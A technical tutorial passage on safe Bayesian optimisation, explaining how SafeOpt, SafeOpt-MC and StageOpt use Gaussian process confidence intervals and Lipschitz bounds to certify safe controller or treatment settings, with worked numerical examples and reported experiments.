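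For spinal cord therapy, Sui and colleagues propose starting from treatments similar to those known to be safe. In one of their film recommendation tests, *S*₀ was a single film, *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5, the top score. SafeOpt's next four suggestions all scored above the safety limit, while an algorithm with no safety rule suggested a film below it on the fourth try.

Artificial tests can make a safe starting set look easier to obtain than it is. Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on 100 randomly generated functions, with 100 different starting points for each, drawn at random from the points above the safety threshold. They could do this because they had generated the functions and knew which points were safe, whereas an engineer with a new machine has no list of safe points to draw from.

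### How strong the evidence for it is

An algorithm of this kind assumes that every policy in *S*₀ is safe. SafeOpt gives each of these policies a lower bound of zero on its safety value before the first experiment, and later measurements can raise that bound but never lower it. If the engineer was wrong about a starting policy, the algorithm will continue to treat it as safe. The failure probability δ does not include the chance of this mistake, so an engineer who is 99% sure of *S*₀ and sets δ = 0.05 should allow for a total failure probability of up to about 6%.

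One good run is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm and a single run gives *g* = 0.4 cm. A policy exactly on the safety limit would give a reading at least this high about one time in five, and a slightly unsafe policy would do so only a little less often. If the engineer tried several settings and kept the one with the best reading, that reading is probably too favourable. An average of 0.4 cm over nine runs is much stronger evidence, because a policy on the limit would give an average that high less than one time in a hundred.

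Showing that a policy is safe takes even more data when conditions physically differ between runs, particularly if the only record is whether each run passed. A policy that breaks the safety limit in half its runs has an even chance of passing a single test. To rule out a violation rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 59 runs in a row without a violation. A controller with years of trouble-free service easily meets this standard if the new task, load and starting position resemble the old ones.

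Repeating the starting policy before the search begins can strengthen the case for *S*₀, and it takes little effort compared with repairing a breakage. Stenger and colleagues recommend it for another reason, to estimate the noise from the spread of the results. But these runs are themselves experiments on the real machine, so the evidence that the first one is safe has to come from elsewhere, such as an operating record, a simulation with a generous margin or a physical argument.

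### Starting points that stall the search

Even a starting policy that is certainly safe may lead nowhere. In the eleven-policy example with ε = 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on where the search begins:

| Starting policy | *g* at the start | Safely reachable set | Best reachable performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | {0} | 0 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1.5 to 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | {4} | 4 |
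| 7 | 0 | {7} | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | {8} | 8 |
| 9 or 10 | 2 or 2.5 | {8, 9, 10} | 10 |

Policy 0 is safe, but its margin is too small to certify even its neighbour, so the search ends at the worst performance available. Moving the start by one position would have made five policies reachable. A cautious policy well inside the safe region is therefore often a better start than a faster one near the limit.

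Policy 2 has a comfortable margin, but every route from it ends at policy 4. A search that starts at policy 9, in a separate safe region, finds the best policy. Sukhija and colleagues report that separate safe regions like these occur when tuning a robot arm's controller. If the engineer knows a safe policy in each region, *S*₀ can contain both. With {2, 9} as the starting set, the learner can reach eight of the nine safe policies, including policy 10. If the engineer doesn't know a safe policy in each region, the learner needs protection beyond the expansion rule, such as a backup policy that can take over during a run.

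Candidates spaced too far apart can also stall a search. Suppose the engineer adds candidates at every quarter step, and *g* follows a straight line between the values in the table. The search can now use policy 0's margin of 0.3 to certify policy 0.25. That policy has a larger margin, and the search continues until it has reached every candidate up to 4.25. But a finer grid doesn't help a search that starts from a policy whose safety value is below ε, such as policy 7, because that policy has no margin for a step of any size.

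An overcautious value of *L* has a similar effect. If the engineer doubles *L* to 2, each whole step from policy 2 needs a margin of 2, but only 1.8 is available, so the search never leaves its starting point.

Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that a small or badly placed *S*₀ can lengthen the search or trap it at a local optimum. They address this by borrowing data from other antennas. To tune a new antenna's tilt, their method finds the antenna that responds most similarly to changes in beam width and adds ten of its tilt results to the new antenna's model. In one illustration, where beam width was the setting being tuned, borrowed data gave the search three separate safe regions from the start. The method assumes that antennas that respond alike to one setting will respond alike to another, an assumption that held in their simulations. If it failed on a real network, the learner could certify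 a setting as safe based on results from an antenna that behaves differently.

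## How can the safety of an untried policy be predicted?

The expansion rule judges each untried policy from one measurement at a time and always assumes the steepest fall that *L* allows. Most algorithms in this field predict safety with a Gaussian process instead, a statistical model that combines all the measurements so far. For every untried policy *a* it gives a predicted safety value μ(*a*) and a standard deviation σ(*a*), which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The algorithm can then certify *a* if

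μ(*a*) − βσ(*a*) ≥ 0.

The confidence multiplier β sets how many standard deviations of error the test allows for. Some papers write √β in its place, so a β of 4 in one paper can mean the same as a β of 2 in another. In the formulas below, β multiplies σ directly.

### The kernel

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values of *g* as random quantities. For any finite set of policies, it assumes that these values follow a joint bell-curve distribution. Before any measurement the predicted value is usually zero everywhere, and a function called the kernel, *k*(*a*, *a′*), gives the covariance of the values at two policies, which describes how strongly they vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

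*k*(*a*, *a′*) = exp(−(*a* − *a′*)²/2).

The kernel equals 1 when the two policies are the same, 0.88 when they are 0.5 apart, 0.61 when they are 1 apart and 0.01 when they are 3 apart. Measuring a policy therefore gives a lot of information about its close neighbours and almost none about policies three units away.

After *n* experiments, the model updates its predictions with two formulas:

μₙ(*a*) = *k*ₙ(*a*)ᵀ (*K*ₙ + λ*I*)⁻¹ *y*ₙ

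σₙ²(*a*) = *k*(*a*, *a*) − *k*ₙ(*a*)ᵀ (*K*ₙ + λ*I*)⁻¹ *k*ₙ(*a*)

Here *y*ₙ is the list of measured values, *k*ₙ(*a*) lists the kernel values between *a* and each tested policy, *K*ₙ is the table of kernel values between the tested policies, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is the model's assumed noise variance. The first formula is a weighted sum of the measurements. The second is the uncertainty before any data minus the amount the experiments have removed. It doesn't contain *y*ₙ, so a surprising measurement shifts the prediction but doesn't widen the interval around it.

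### One measurement

Suppose the learner has run policy 0 once and measured *g* = 2, with a noise variance of 0.01. The matrices then shrink to single numbers:

μ(*a*) = 2*k*(*a*, 0)/1.01 and σ²(*a*) = 1 − *k*(*a*, 0)²/1.01.

At *a* = 0.5 the kernel value is 0.882, so the prediction is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48. At *a* = 1 they are 1.20 and 0.80. Both predictions are comfortably positive, but the lower bounds depend on β:

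| β | Lower bound at *a* = 0.5 | Lower bound at *a* = 1 | Farthest certified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | −0.39 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −1.19 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.17 | −1.99 | 0.46 |

Which policies count as safe depends on β. With the same machine and the same measurement, policy 0.5 is certified as safe if β is 3 but not if β is 4. Far from policy 0, the prediction returns to zero and the standard deviation to 1, so the lower bound approaches −β and no policy there is certified as safe.

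If β is 2, the learner may run policy 0.5 as a second experiment. Suppose it measures 1.8. The prediction at *a* = 1 rises only from 1.20 to 1.28, but the standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.34. The lower bound therefore rises from −0.39 to 0.60, and policy 1 is now certified. The new measurement has a weight of 1.48 in this prediction and the old one −0.69, because the model extrapolates the decline from 2 to 1.8 as well as averaging nearby values.

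### The length scale

In the kernel above, a distance of 1 is moderately far. An engineer can change this by dividing the distance by a length scale *l*, which gives exp(−(*a* − *a′*)²/(2*l*²)). An engineer who expects *g* to change slowly would choose a long length scale. With *l* = 2, the single measurement at policy 0 gives policy 0.5 a lower bound of 0.86, even for β = 4. With *l* = 0.5, policy 0.5 is as uncertain as policy 1 was with *l* = 1, and its lower bound is −0.39 for β = 2.

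When a policy has several parameters, each can have its own length scale, since a controller may respond sharply to one gain and barely to another. Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with separate length scales and either the squared exponential kernel or a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. Engineers usually choose the length scales that make the measurements so far most probable. This can give poor estimates when there are few measurements, so Stenger and colleagues also advise putting a prior on the length scales, which pulls the estimates towards values the engineer considers plausible.

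### Performance and several constraints in one model

An engineer can fit a separate Gaussian process to the objective *f* and to each safety constraint *gᵢ*. Berkenkamp and colleagues combine these functions into one, *h*(*a*, *i*), which equals *f*(*a*) when *i* = 0 and *gᵢ*(*a*) when *i* = 1, …, *q*. Since *i* is just an extra input, the formulas for μ and σ still apply, and each experiment adds *q* + 1 measurements.

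For one constraint, their example kernel has a part for *f*, a part for *g* and a shared part. Two values of the same function covary through its own part and the shared part, while a value of *f* and a value of *g* covary only through the shared part. If the shared part is zero, performance measurements don't affect safety predictions. If oscillation makes a controller both track badly and swing close to the wall, a positive shared part lets a good tracking score raise the predicted clearance. Every experiment measures both performance and safety, so this helps most when the safety measurement is the noisier of the two.

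Treating everything as one function also let Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the proofs of Sui and colleagues from a single function to any number of constraints.

### Every policy and every iteration

With β = 2, an interval covers about 95% of a bell curve's probability, but that figure applies to only one policy at one moment. A search with 1,000 candidates and 50 experiments computes 50,000 intervals for each constraint, and a single interval whose lower bound is too high can be enough to break the machine. The search also favours policies with high lower bounds, which makes it more likely to pick one whose bound is too high.

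The interval has to hold at every iteration for a similar reason. Suppose a learner reruns a doubtful policy until its lower bound turns positive. If the interval is valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance, the learner can eventually certify an unsafe policy by waiting for a lucky average. The required statement is therefore

P(|*g*(*a*) − μₙ(*a*)| ≤ βₙσₙ(*a*) for every *a* in *A* and every *n*) ≥ 1 − δ.

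One way to do this is to divide δ equally among the intervals. With δ = 0.05 and 50,000 intervals, each may fail with a probability of one in a million, and the bell curve then gives β ≈ 4.9. This calculation is Bayesian, since it assumes that *g* was drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The 95% probability is therefore an average over all the functions that could have been drawn.

A particular robot arm has only one *g*. If that function falls more steeply than typical draws from the model, the Bayesian intervals may fail in nearly every tuning campaign on that arm, even though they hold for 95% of the functions the model can generate. A frequentist bound must hold with probability 1 − δ for each function that meets a stated condition. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to calculate μ and σ, but the proof does not assume that *g* was drawn from it. The review *Gaussian processes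 for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds for applications that need robust safety guarantees.

### The RKHS norm

The usual condition limits the complexity of *g*, measured by its RKHS norm. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is a collection of functions built from a kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, the building blocks are smooth bumps, each centred on some policy. A sum of bumps with heights α₁, …, α_m, centred on policies *a*₁, …, *a*_m, is the function

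*g*(*a*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *k*(*a*, *a*ᵢ),

and its norm ‖*g*‖ is given by

‖*g*‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ *k*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

The full space also includes the limits of such sums. A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A function that changes quickly over a short distance needs tall bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, and these make the norm large. For example, a function equal to 1 at both policy 0 and policy 0.5 can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one equal to 1 at policy 0 and −1 at policy 0.5 must have a norm of at least 4.1.

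The engineer supplies an upper bound *B* on ‖*g*‖. Like *L* in the expansion rule, *B* limits how quickly safety can change. Suppose the measurement of 2 in the one-measurement example were exact. Any function with *g*(0) = 2 and *g*(0.5) ≤ 0 has a norm of at least 4.25. If the engineer knows that ‖*g*‖ is at most *B* = 3, policy 0.5 must be safe.

This condition differs from the Bayesian one. According to the same review, the RKHS is typically smaller than the set of functions a Gaussian process can generate, and more so for smoother kernels. Assuming a finite norm may therefore exclude many functions that are typical under the model.

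### Theoretical values of β

The multiplier that most analyses of safe Bayesian optimisation use comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. They proved that the interval holds for all policies and all iterations at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

βₙ = *B* + *R*√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The first term, *B*, allows for the shape of *g* between the tested policies. The square-root term allows for noise, and its factor *R* is the noise scale. The noise ε must be *R*-sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of exp(*s*ε) is at most exp(*s*²*R*²/2) for every number *s*, whatever happened in earlier experiments. This makes large errors rare, roughly as they are under a bell curve with standard deviation *R*. Noise that averages zero meets the condition if it follows that bell curve or never exceeds *R* in size.

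Confidence intervals of this type require the noise in each experiment to have zero mean, given the earlier experiments. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) warns that these shrinking intervals can mislead when the noise is not independent with zero mean. For example, if a distance sensor has slipped and overstates every clearance by 1 cm, more runs will narrow the interval around a wrong value.

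The remaining quantity, γₙ, is the maximum information gain. For a given set of *n* experiments, the information gain is

½ ln det(*I* + *K*ₙ/λ),

where det is the determinant, a single number computed from the matrix. If the Gaussian process model were true, this would be the mutual information between the unknown safety values and their noisy measurements, or roughly how much the experiments reveal about *g*. With λ = 0.01, one experiment gains 2.31. Repeating it adds only 0.34, because the model already knows that value fairly well, while an experiment on a distant policy adds another 2.31. The maximum γₙ is the gain from the *n* most informative experiments in *A*.

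How fast γₙ grows depends on the kernel and the number of policy parameters. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, found the growth rates up to constant factors. For the squared exponential kernel, γₙ grows only like a power of ln *n*. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and *d* parameters, it grows like *n* to the power *d*/(2ν + *d*). With ν = 5/2, a hundredfold increase in experiments multiplies γₙ by about 4 for two parameters and about 17 for eight. There is more to learn when the function is rougher or has more parameters, so β has to grow faster.

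Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula was a large improvement. They compare it with the older formula that the first SafeOpt paper used, which is √(2*B*² + 300γₙ₋₁ ln³(*n*/δ)) for experiment *n*. With *B* = 3 and δ = 0.05, the older formula would give a β of nearly 190 after the single measurement in the example.

### A multiplier computed from the data

The maximum γₙ depends on experiments that the learner may never run. Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend a formula that they derive from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

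βₙ = *B* + (*R*/√λ) √(ln det(*I* + *K*ₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The determinant uses only the policies actually tested, and *K*ₙ has already been computed for the predictions. It never contributes more than γₙ would, because γₙ is the maximum over all possible choices of policies. The formula also holds for any positive λ, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets λ to 1 + 2/*T* for a campaign of *T* experiments, so an engineer would have to change the units before applying the theorem to the example.

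The difference can be large when the tested policies are close together, as they tend to be early in a safe search. Suppose *A* is 30 units wide and the learner has run the same policy ten times, with *R* = 0.1, λ = 0.01, *B* = 3 and δ = 0.05. The actual information gain is 3.5, but ten widely spaced experiments would have given 23. The determinant formula gives β = 6.6, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula, after the change of units, gives about 10.4.

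Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) gave a simpler proof of the underlying result in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*. They remarked that research on this kind of optimisation had largely overlooked the result, and that others had since independently rediscovered weaker versions of it.

Even this formula is cautious. After the single measurement at policy 0, β is 6.26, so the lower bound at *a* = 0.5 is −1.25 and the farthest certified policy is 0.29. But with *B* = 3, an exact measurement would prove policy 0.5 safe. Noise of 0.1 accounts for only part of this gap, because if the true value at policy 0 is between 1.8 and 2.2, no function with norm at most 3 can fall below 0.46 at policy 0.5. Much of the caution comes from how the proof combines the uncertainties and from requiring the interval to hold for every policy and every iteration.

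### How much narrower could the intervals be?

The formula is wasteful partly because it multiplies the whole noise allowance by σ(*a*). Far from the data, σ(*a*) is large because nobody has tested anything nearby, but noise in distant measurements hardly affects the prediction there. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the single β times σ with two separate margins. One is *B* times the uncertainty that would remain without noise, and the other depends on how strongly measurement noise can move the prediction at *a*.

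In the one-measurement example with *B* = 3, δ = 0.05 and a candidate range 10 units wide, the new formula reduces the margin at *a* = 0.5 from 3.0 to about 2.0. This raises the lower bound from −1.25 to about −0.25, which is still too low to certify the policy. In the paper's own simulations, with up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements and one to three inputs, the new intervals were narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs. The paper also derives versions for noise with heavier tails than a bell curve. But if the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the interval that covers all policies can become too wide to use.

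Teutsch and colleagues treat the tested policies as fixed in advance, but a safe search chooses policies in response to earlier results. This can make the errors systematic. For example, a learner might retest a policy after a poor result but move on after a good one, so errors that make a policy look better than it is are more likely to go uncorrected. The proofs behind the γₙ and determinant formulas allow for such choices, which is a good reason to keep using those formulas when the guarantee matters.

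For some kernels, intervals must be wider when the learner chooses experiments as it goes. When experiments are fixed in advance, β needs to grow only logarithmically with *n* for suitable kernels, and researchers had asked whether the same holds for experiments chosen along the way. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that it does not hold for every kernel. They constructed a kernel and a rule for choosing experiments under which the prediction error at one fixed point is, with probability above one half, at least a constant times *B* + *R*√(γₙ/λ) standard deviations. For that kernel, no tighter analysis can remove the √γₙ growth from an interval of the form μ ± βσ. The question remains open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the two that engineers mostly use. The theorem also concerns large *n*, so better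 constants could still narrow the intervals in a campaign of 30 experiments.

All these formulas need *B*, which engineers rarely know. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* avoids it by simulation. Its algorithm generates many random functions from a model the engineer chooses, adjusts each one to fit the measurements after allowing for random noise, and uses the lowest and highest values at each policy as the interval. The model can include functions with sudden jumps, which a squared exponential kernel rules out. But the guarantee holds on average over the functions the model can generate, so an engineer whose machine is unlike most of them loses the worst-case protection that *B* was meant to provide.

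## How does SafeOpt choose the next experiment?

The learner uses confidence intervals to certify which policies it may run next, and usually several qualify. The certified policy with the best predicted performance may improve the machine at once, while a mediocre one at the edge of the certified set may lead to better policies that the learner cannot yet certify. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, identifies the certified policies that might be the best and those that might extend the certified set, then runs the policy from either group with the widest confidence interval.

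### Why the most promising safe policy is not enough

A simpler rule would run the certified policy with the highest μ + βσ, the usual Bayesian optimisation formula. Sui and colleagues call this Safe-UCB (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) and compared SafeOpt with it and with the unrestricted version, GP-UCB. Safe-UCB can stall when the policies at the edge of the certified set perform badly. Their upper bounds are low, so it never runs them, even if a much better region lies just beyond.

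The first comparison used the 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, and every search ran for 100 experiments. On average, SafeOpt came closer than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value, because Safe-UCB sometimes did not test low-scoring policies at the edge of the safe set and settled on a local optimum. GP-UCB found higher values than either, but some of its experiments fell below the safety threshold. The conditions were ideal because the functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithms used to make predictions.

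The other two comparisons used real data. One used 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films, with the average rating as the safety threshold. The algorithms could recommend only films the person had already rated, so every recommendation had a known score. The other used muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, recorded during 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. In both, GP-UCB soon chose something below the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely did, and their average scores were nearly the same, although SafeOpt explored slightly more films. In these two comparisons, then, most of the protection came from the certified set, which both algorithms have, and SafeOpt's extra exploration to expand that set made little difference.

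That may be because performance and safety were the same function in all three tests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* compares this case with one where the two functions are independent, using 50 random problems with two policy parameters. One of its algorithms, max-value entropy search, runs the policy expected to reveal most about the highest achievable performance. When restricted to certified policies, it matched SafeOpt if the functions were the same, because the edge of the certified set was often also a promising place to look for the optimum. It did very badly if they were independent. Deliberate expansion therefore matters most when safety is separate from performance, as it usually is on a machine.

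### One round of the search

Berkenkamp and colleagues' SafeOpt-MC ("multiple constraints") extends SafeOpt to problems with separate safety constraints. It assumes a finite candidate set *A* and a known Lipschitz constant *L*.

SafeOpt starts each round by updating the confidence intervals for the objective and every constraint. The Gaussian process gives a new interval μ ± βσ for each policy, and the algorithm keeps only the part that overlaps with the previous interval. If the old interval was [1.0, 2.4] and the new one is [0.8, 2.0], the algorithm uses [1.0, 2.0]. This is valid because, if both intervals contain the true value, so does their overlap. Lower bounds therefore never fall and upper bounds never rise, so the certified set never shrinks. If two intervals for the same value don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong.

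Let *lᵢ*(*a*) and *uᵢ*(*a*) be the lower and upper ends of these intervals, with *i* = 0 for the objective and *i* = 1, …, *q* for the constraints. The algorithm certifies a policy *a′* if, for every constraint *i*, some already certified policy *a* satisfies

*lᵢ*(*a*) − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| ≥ 0.

This is the earlier expansion rule with the model's lower bound in place of the measured value minus ε.

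The next step is to find the possible maximisers, the certified policies that could still turn out to be the best. A policy *a* qualifies if

*u₀*(*a*) ≥ the highest *l₀*(*a′*) of any certified policy *a′*.

A policy that fails this test performs worse than some other certified policy even at the top of its interval, so running it cannot directly improve the recommendation.

It may still be useful as a possible expander. A certified policy *a* is a possible expander if, for at least one constraint *i* and at least one uncertified policy *a′*,

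*uᵢ*(*a*) − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| > 0.

Unlike the certification test, which uses the lower bound, this test uses the upper bound to check whether the best plausible safety result at *a* would support a new certificate for at least one constraint.

The algorithm then finds the widest of the *q* + 1 intervals for each policy on either list, and runs the policy whose widest interval is largest. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered running the most uncertain policy in the whole certified set, but this would use experiments on policies that can neither be the best nor extend the set. Early in the search, the widest intervals tend to lie at the edge of the certified set, so SafeOpt-MC mostly expands the set. Later it alternates between expanding the set and comparing the leading candidates.

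The units matter because the rule compares interval widths across functions. Recording clearance in millimetres instead of centimetres makes the clearance intervals ten times as wide and can change which policy runs next. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the measurements, or scaling each width by that function's expected variation under the model.

The engineer can stop after any round and use the certified policy with the highest lower bound on performance, *l₀*(*a*). This can mean choosing a well-tested policy over one with slightly better predicted performance but a much wider confidence interval.

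### The eleven policies again

In the earlier example, policies 0 to 4 have true safety values of 0.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and policies 5 and 6 are unsafe. Performance is *f*(*a*) = *a*, *L* is 1, and the search starts from policy 2. To follow SafeOpt-MC by hand, suppose that performance is known to within 0.2 for a tested policy and 0.5 for a certified but untested one. Suppose also that the safety interval of a certified but untested policy is 2.8 wide and centred on the true value, and that running a policy narrows its safety interval to the one in the table.

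| Policy run | Its interval for *g* | Newly certified | Possible maximisers afterwards | Possible expanders afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1.6, 2.4] | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | [1.2, 1.8] | 4 | 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 1 | [1.2, 1.8] | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | [0.2, 0.8] | none | 4 | none |

After the first experiment, policy 2 has a lower bound of 1.6. Certifying a neighbour as safe requires a lower bound of at least 1, so policies 1 and 3 are both certified. They tie for the widest interval, and the algorithm happens to run policy 3. Its lower bound of 1.2 certifies policy 4 by a margin of 0.2.

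Policies 1 and 4 then tie, and the algorithm happens to run policy 1. Policy 1 cannot be the best, since its performance is at most 1.5 and policy 3 is already known to achieve at least 2.8. The algorithm runs it only because doing so might extend the certified set, and the result does certify policy 0. This is no use, because policy 0 performs worst of all. Policy 0 is also too far from any uncertified policy to be an expander, so the algorithm never runs it.

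Policy 4 is now the only one left on either list. Before the run, its safety value could have been as high as 1.9, enough to certify policy 5. Now it is at most 0.8, less than the 1 needed for another step. Policy 3 can't certify policy 5 either, because it is two steps away and its upper bound is 1.8, less than the 2 needed. Expansion therefore ends after four experiments. Any further experiments would rerun policy 4 to narrow its intervals. The algorithm recommends policy 4, whose performance is at least 3.8.

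### The guarantee

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt is both safe and, eventually, close to optimal. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the theorem to several constraints. It assumes that the starting policies are safe, that the functions have Lipschitz constant *L* and a combined RKHS norm of at most *B*, that the noise is *R*-sub-Gaussian, and that β is large enough for the intervals to hold everywhere throughout the search. Let *N*₀ be the number of policies that the expansion rule could reach with exact measurements, and let *T* be the smallest whole number for which

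*T* / (β²γ) ≥ 8(*N*₀ + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/*R*²)),

where β is the multiplier at experiment *T* and γ is the maximum information gain from (*q* + 1)*T* measurements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements hold:

- Every experiment satisfies every safety constraint.
- From experiment *T* onwards, the recommended policy performs within ε of the best policy in the safely reachable set for accuracy ε.

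The proof of safety is by induction. The starting policies are safe by assumption. Suppose every policy certified so far is safe, and the algorithm certifies *a′* from *a*. The lower bound *lᵢ*(*a*) is no higher than the true value *gᵢ*(*a*), so the Lipschitz condition ensures that *gᵢ*(*a′*) is at least *lᵢ*(*a*) − *L* · |*a* − *a′*|, which is at least zero. This argument holds however the algorithm chooses its experiments, provided it tries only certified policies.

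From its two lists, SafeOpt always runs the policy with the widest interval, and near-optimality depends on this rule. Running a policy with a wide interval yields a lot of information, and γ limits the total information available. As long as the certified set stays the same, the lists can only lose members, because upper bounds fall and the best lower bound rises. After enough experiments, every interval on the lists is therefore at most ε wide.

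Suppose this has happened and some uncertified policy *a′* is still reachable in one step at accuracy ε. Then there is a certified policy *a* for which *gᵢ*(*a*) − ε − *L* · |*a* − *a′*| ≥ 0. (With several constraints, there may be a different *a* for each.) The upper bound at *a* is at least *gᵢ*(*a*), so *a* is on the list of possible expanders, and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is then at least *gᵢ*(*a*) − ε, which is enough to certify *a′*, contradicting the assumption that it is uncertified. So either the certified set grows or the algorithm has already certified everything reachable at accuracy ε. The set can grow at most *N*₀ times, because correct lower bounds never certify more policies than exact measurements would.

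Once the set of certified policies has stopped growing, the best policy in it must be on the list of possible maximisers, since its upper bound is at least its true performance. Its interval is at most ε wide, so its lower bound is within ε of its true performance. The recommended policy has a lower bound at least as high, so its true performance is within ε of the best certified policy's.

### How many experiments does it take?

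The bound *T* is finite for any finite set of candidates, because γ then eventually grows only logarithmically. But *T* is far too large to use for planning. In the eleven-policy example, *N*₀ is 5, and with *R* = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 the right-hand side is 260. If *f* and *g* had separate models with the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, *T* would be more than 100,000 even with β as low as 3. The run above finished expanding after four experiments.

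Part of the gap arises because the bound allows for the slowest possible expansion, in which the set grows by one policy at a time and the algorithm must narrow all the relevant intervals to ε before each addition. The bound is also sensitive to choices that barely affect the machine. Halving the grid spacing for two parameters roughly quadruples *N*₀, and so multiplies *T* by about four or more, even though neighbouring policies on the finer grid behave almost identically. Halving ε also at least quadruples *T*.

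Sui and colleagues point out that the search can stop before *T* if every interval on the two lists is at most ε wide, with the same guarantee of near-optimality. The algorithm can check this after each round, using the data collected so far. The theorem shows that the condition will eventually be met.

### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

A popular version of SafeOpt omits the Lipschitz constant *L*, which is often hard to estimate, and checks only that the model's lower bound, μ − βσ, is at least 0 for every constraint. Sui and colleagues had already suggested accepting a policy that passes either this test or the Lipschitz test. They could still prove a version of their theorem, with the total number of candidates in place of *N*₀ + 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the version without *L* to their earlier paper, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*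 (2015), which applied SafeOpt to controller tuning.

The two tests can give different results. In the run above, policy 4's own safety interval was [−0.9, 1.9] before it was tried, so the model alone would not have certified it. It was certified using policy 3 and the value of *L*. In other cases the model certifies more policies, because it combines several measurements.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version without *L* keeps the safety guarantee, because every certified policy is safe if the confidence intervals are valid. They do not prove that this version explores everything reachable, and they describe such a proof as difficult. Without *L*, the safety guarantee also depends entirely on the kernel and the norm bound *B*.

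Without *L*, the algorithm can identify possible expanders by adding an imaginary result at the top of a policy's interval, updating the model, and checking whether any new policy passes the safety test. This takes a lot of computation because the algorithm repeats it for many certified policies in every round, and the amount grows with the number of candidates on the grid. Zagorowska and colleagues avoid the grid by solving a series of continuous optimisation problems to find the next policy, while keeping SafeOpt's definitions of maximisers and expanders.

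### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which separates SafeOpt's two tasks, expanding the safe set and optimising within it. StageOpt first runs only possible expanders, always choosing the one with the widest safety interval. Once all their safety intervals are narrower than a chosen threshold, it switches to ordinary Bayesian optimisation among the certified policies.

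Separating the two stages avoids comparing the width of a performance interval with that of a safety interval, which may be in different units. It also lets the stages use different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors could ask only about comfort in the first stage and start measuring the treatment's benefit in the second. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues prove a separate bound for each stage, and the bound for expansion has much the same form as SafeOpt's.

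StageOpt also has a stricter test for expanders. A single policy must be able to certify the same new policy for every constraint at once, whereas SafeOpt-MC counts a policy as an expander if it could help with only one. The stricter test can save experiments, but it may also miss useful ones. Suppose that policy A has a large margin on temperature and a small one on pressure, and policy B has the reverse. Together they might certify a third policy, since both algorithms allow different policies to certify different constraints. Once StageOpt has measured the small margins well, neither A nor B passes its expander test, so it may stop before it has measured their large margins precisely enough to certify the third policy.

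In their main comparison, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues ran each algorithm for 100 experiments from 10 starting points on each of 30 random problems. The problems had either one safety function or three, and the candidates formed a 25 × 25 grid. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found a good policy sooner, although the two performed similarly with a single safety function. The set-up may have favoured StageOpt because the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as performance did. Unless SafeOpt rescales the widths of its confidence intervals, uncertainty about performance will dominate its choices.

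A third method in the comparison was constrained expected improvement, a standard method that can limit the probability of failure only for each experiment separately. Matching an overall limit of 10% over 100 experiments required keeping each experiment's probability of failure below 0.1%. This limit was so strict that the method failed to find the best policy.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also used a version of StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient relearning to grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode array on the spinal cord. The second stage relied on comparisons between patterns instead of numerical scores. None of the patterns was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region, and after about 400, the chosen patterns outperformed the physicians' own best choice. This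 is encouraging evidence of safety in a setting where an unsafe pattern could hurt the patient. The evidence of improvement is weaker because it comes from one patient without a control. The method assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, but ten weeks of practice could have improved the patient's grip regardless of the pattern.

However, mapping the whole reachable set first may waste experiments. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that the best policy is often far from the edge of that set. If each run on a machine takes an hour, an engineer may prefer an algorithm that starts improving performance straight away.

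### Choosing experiments by what they reveal

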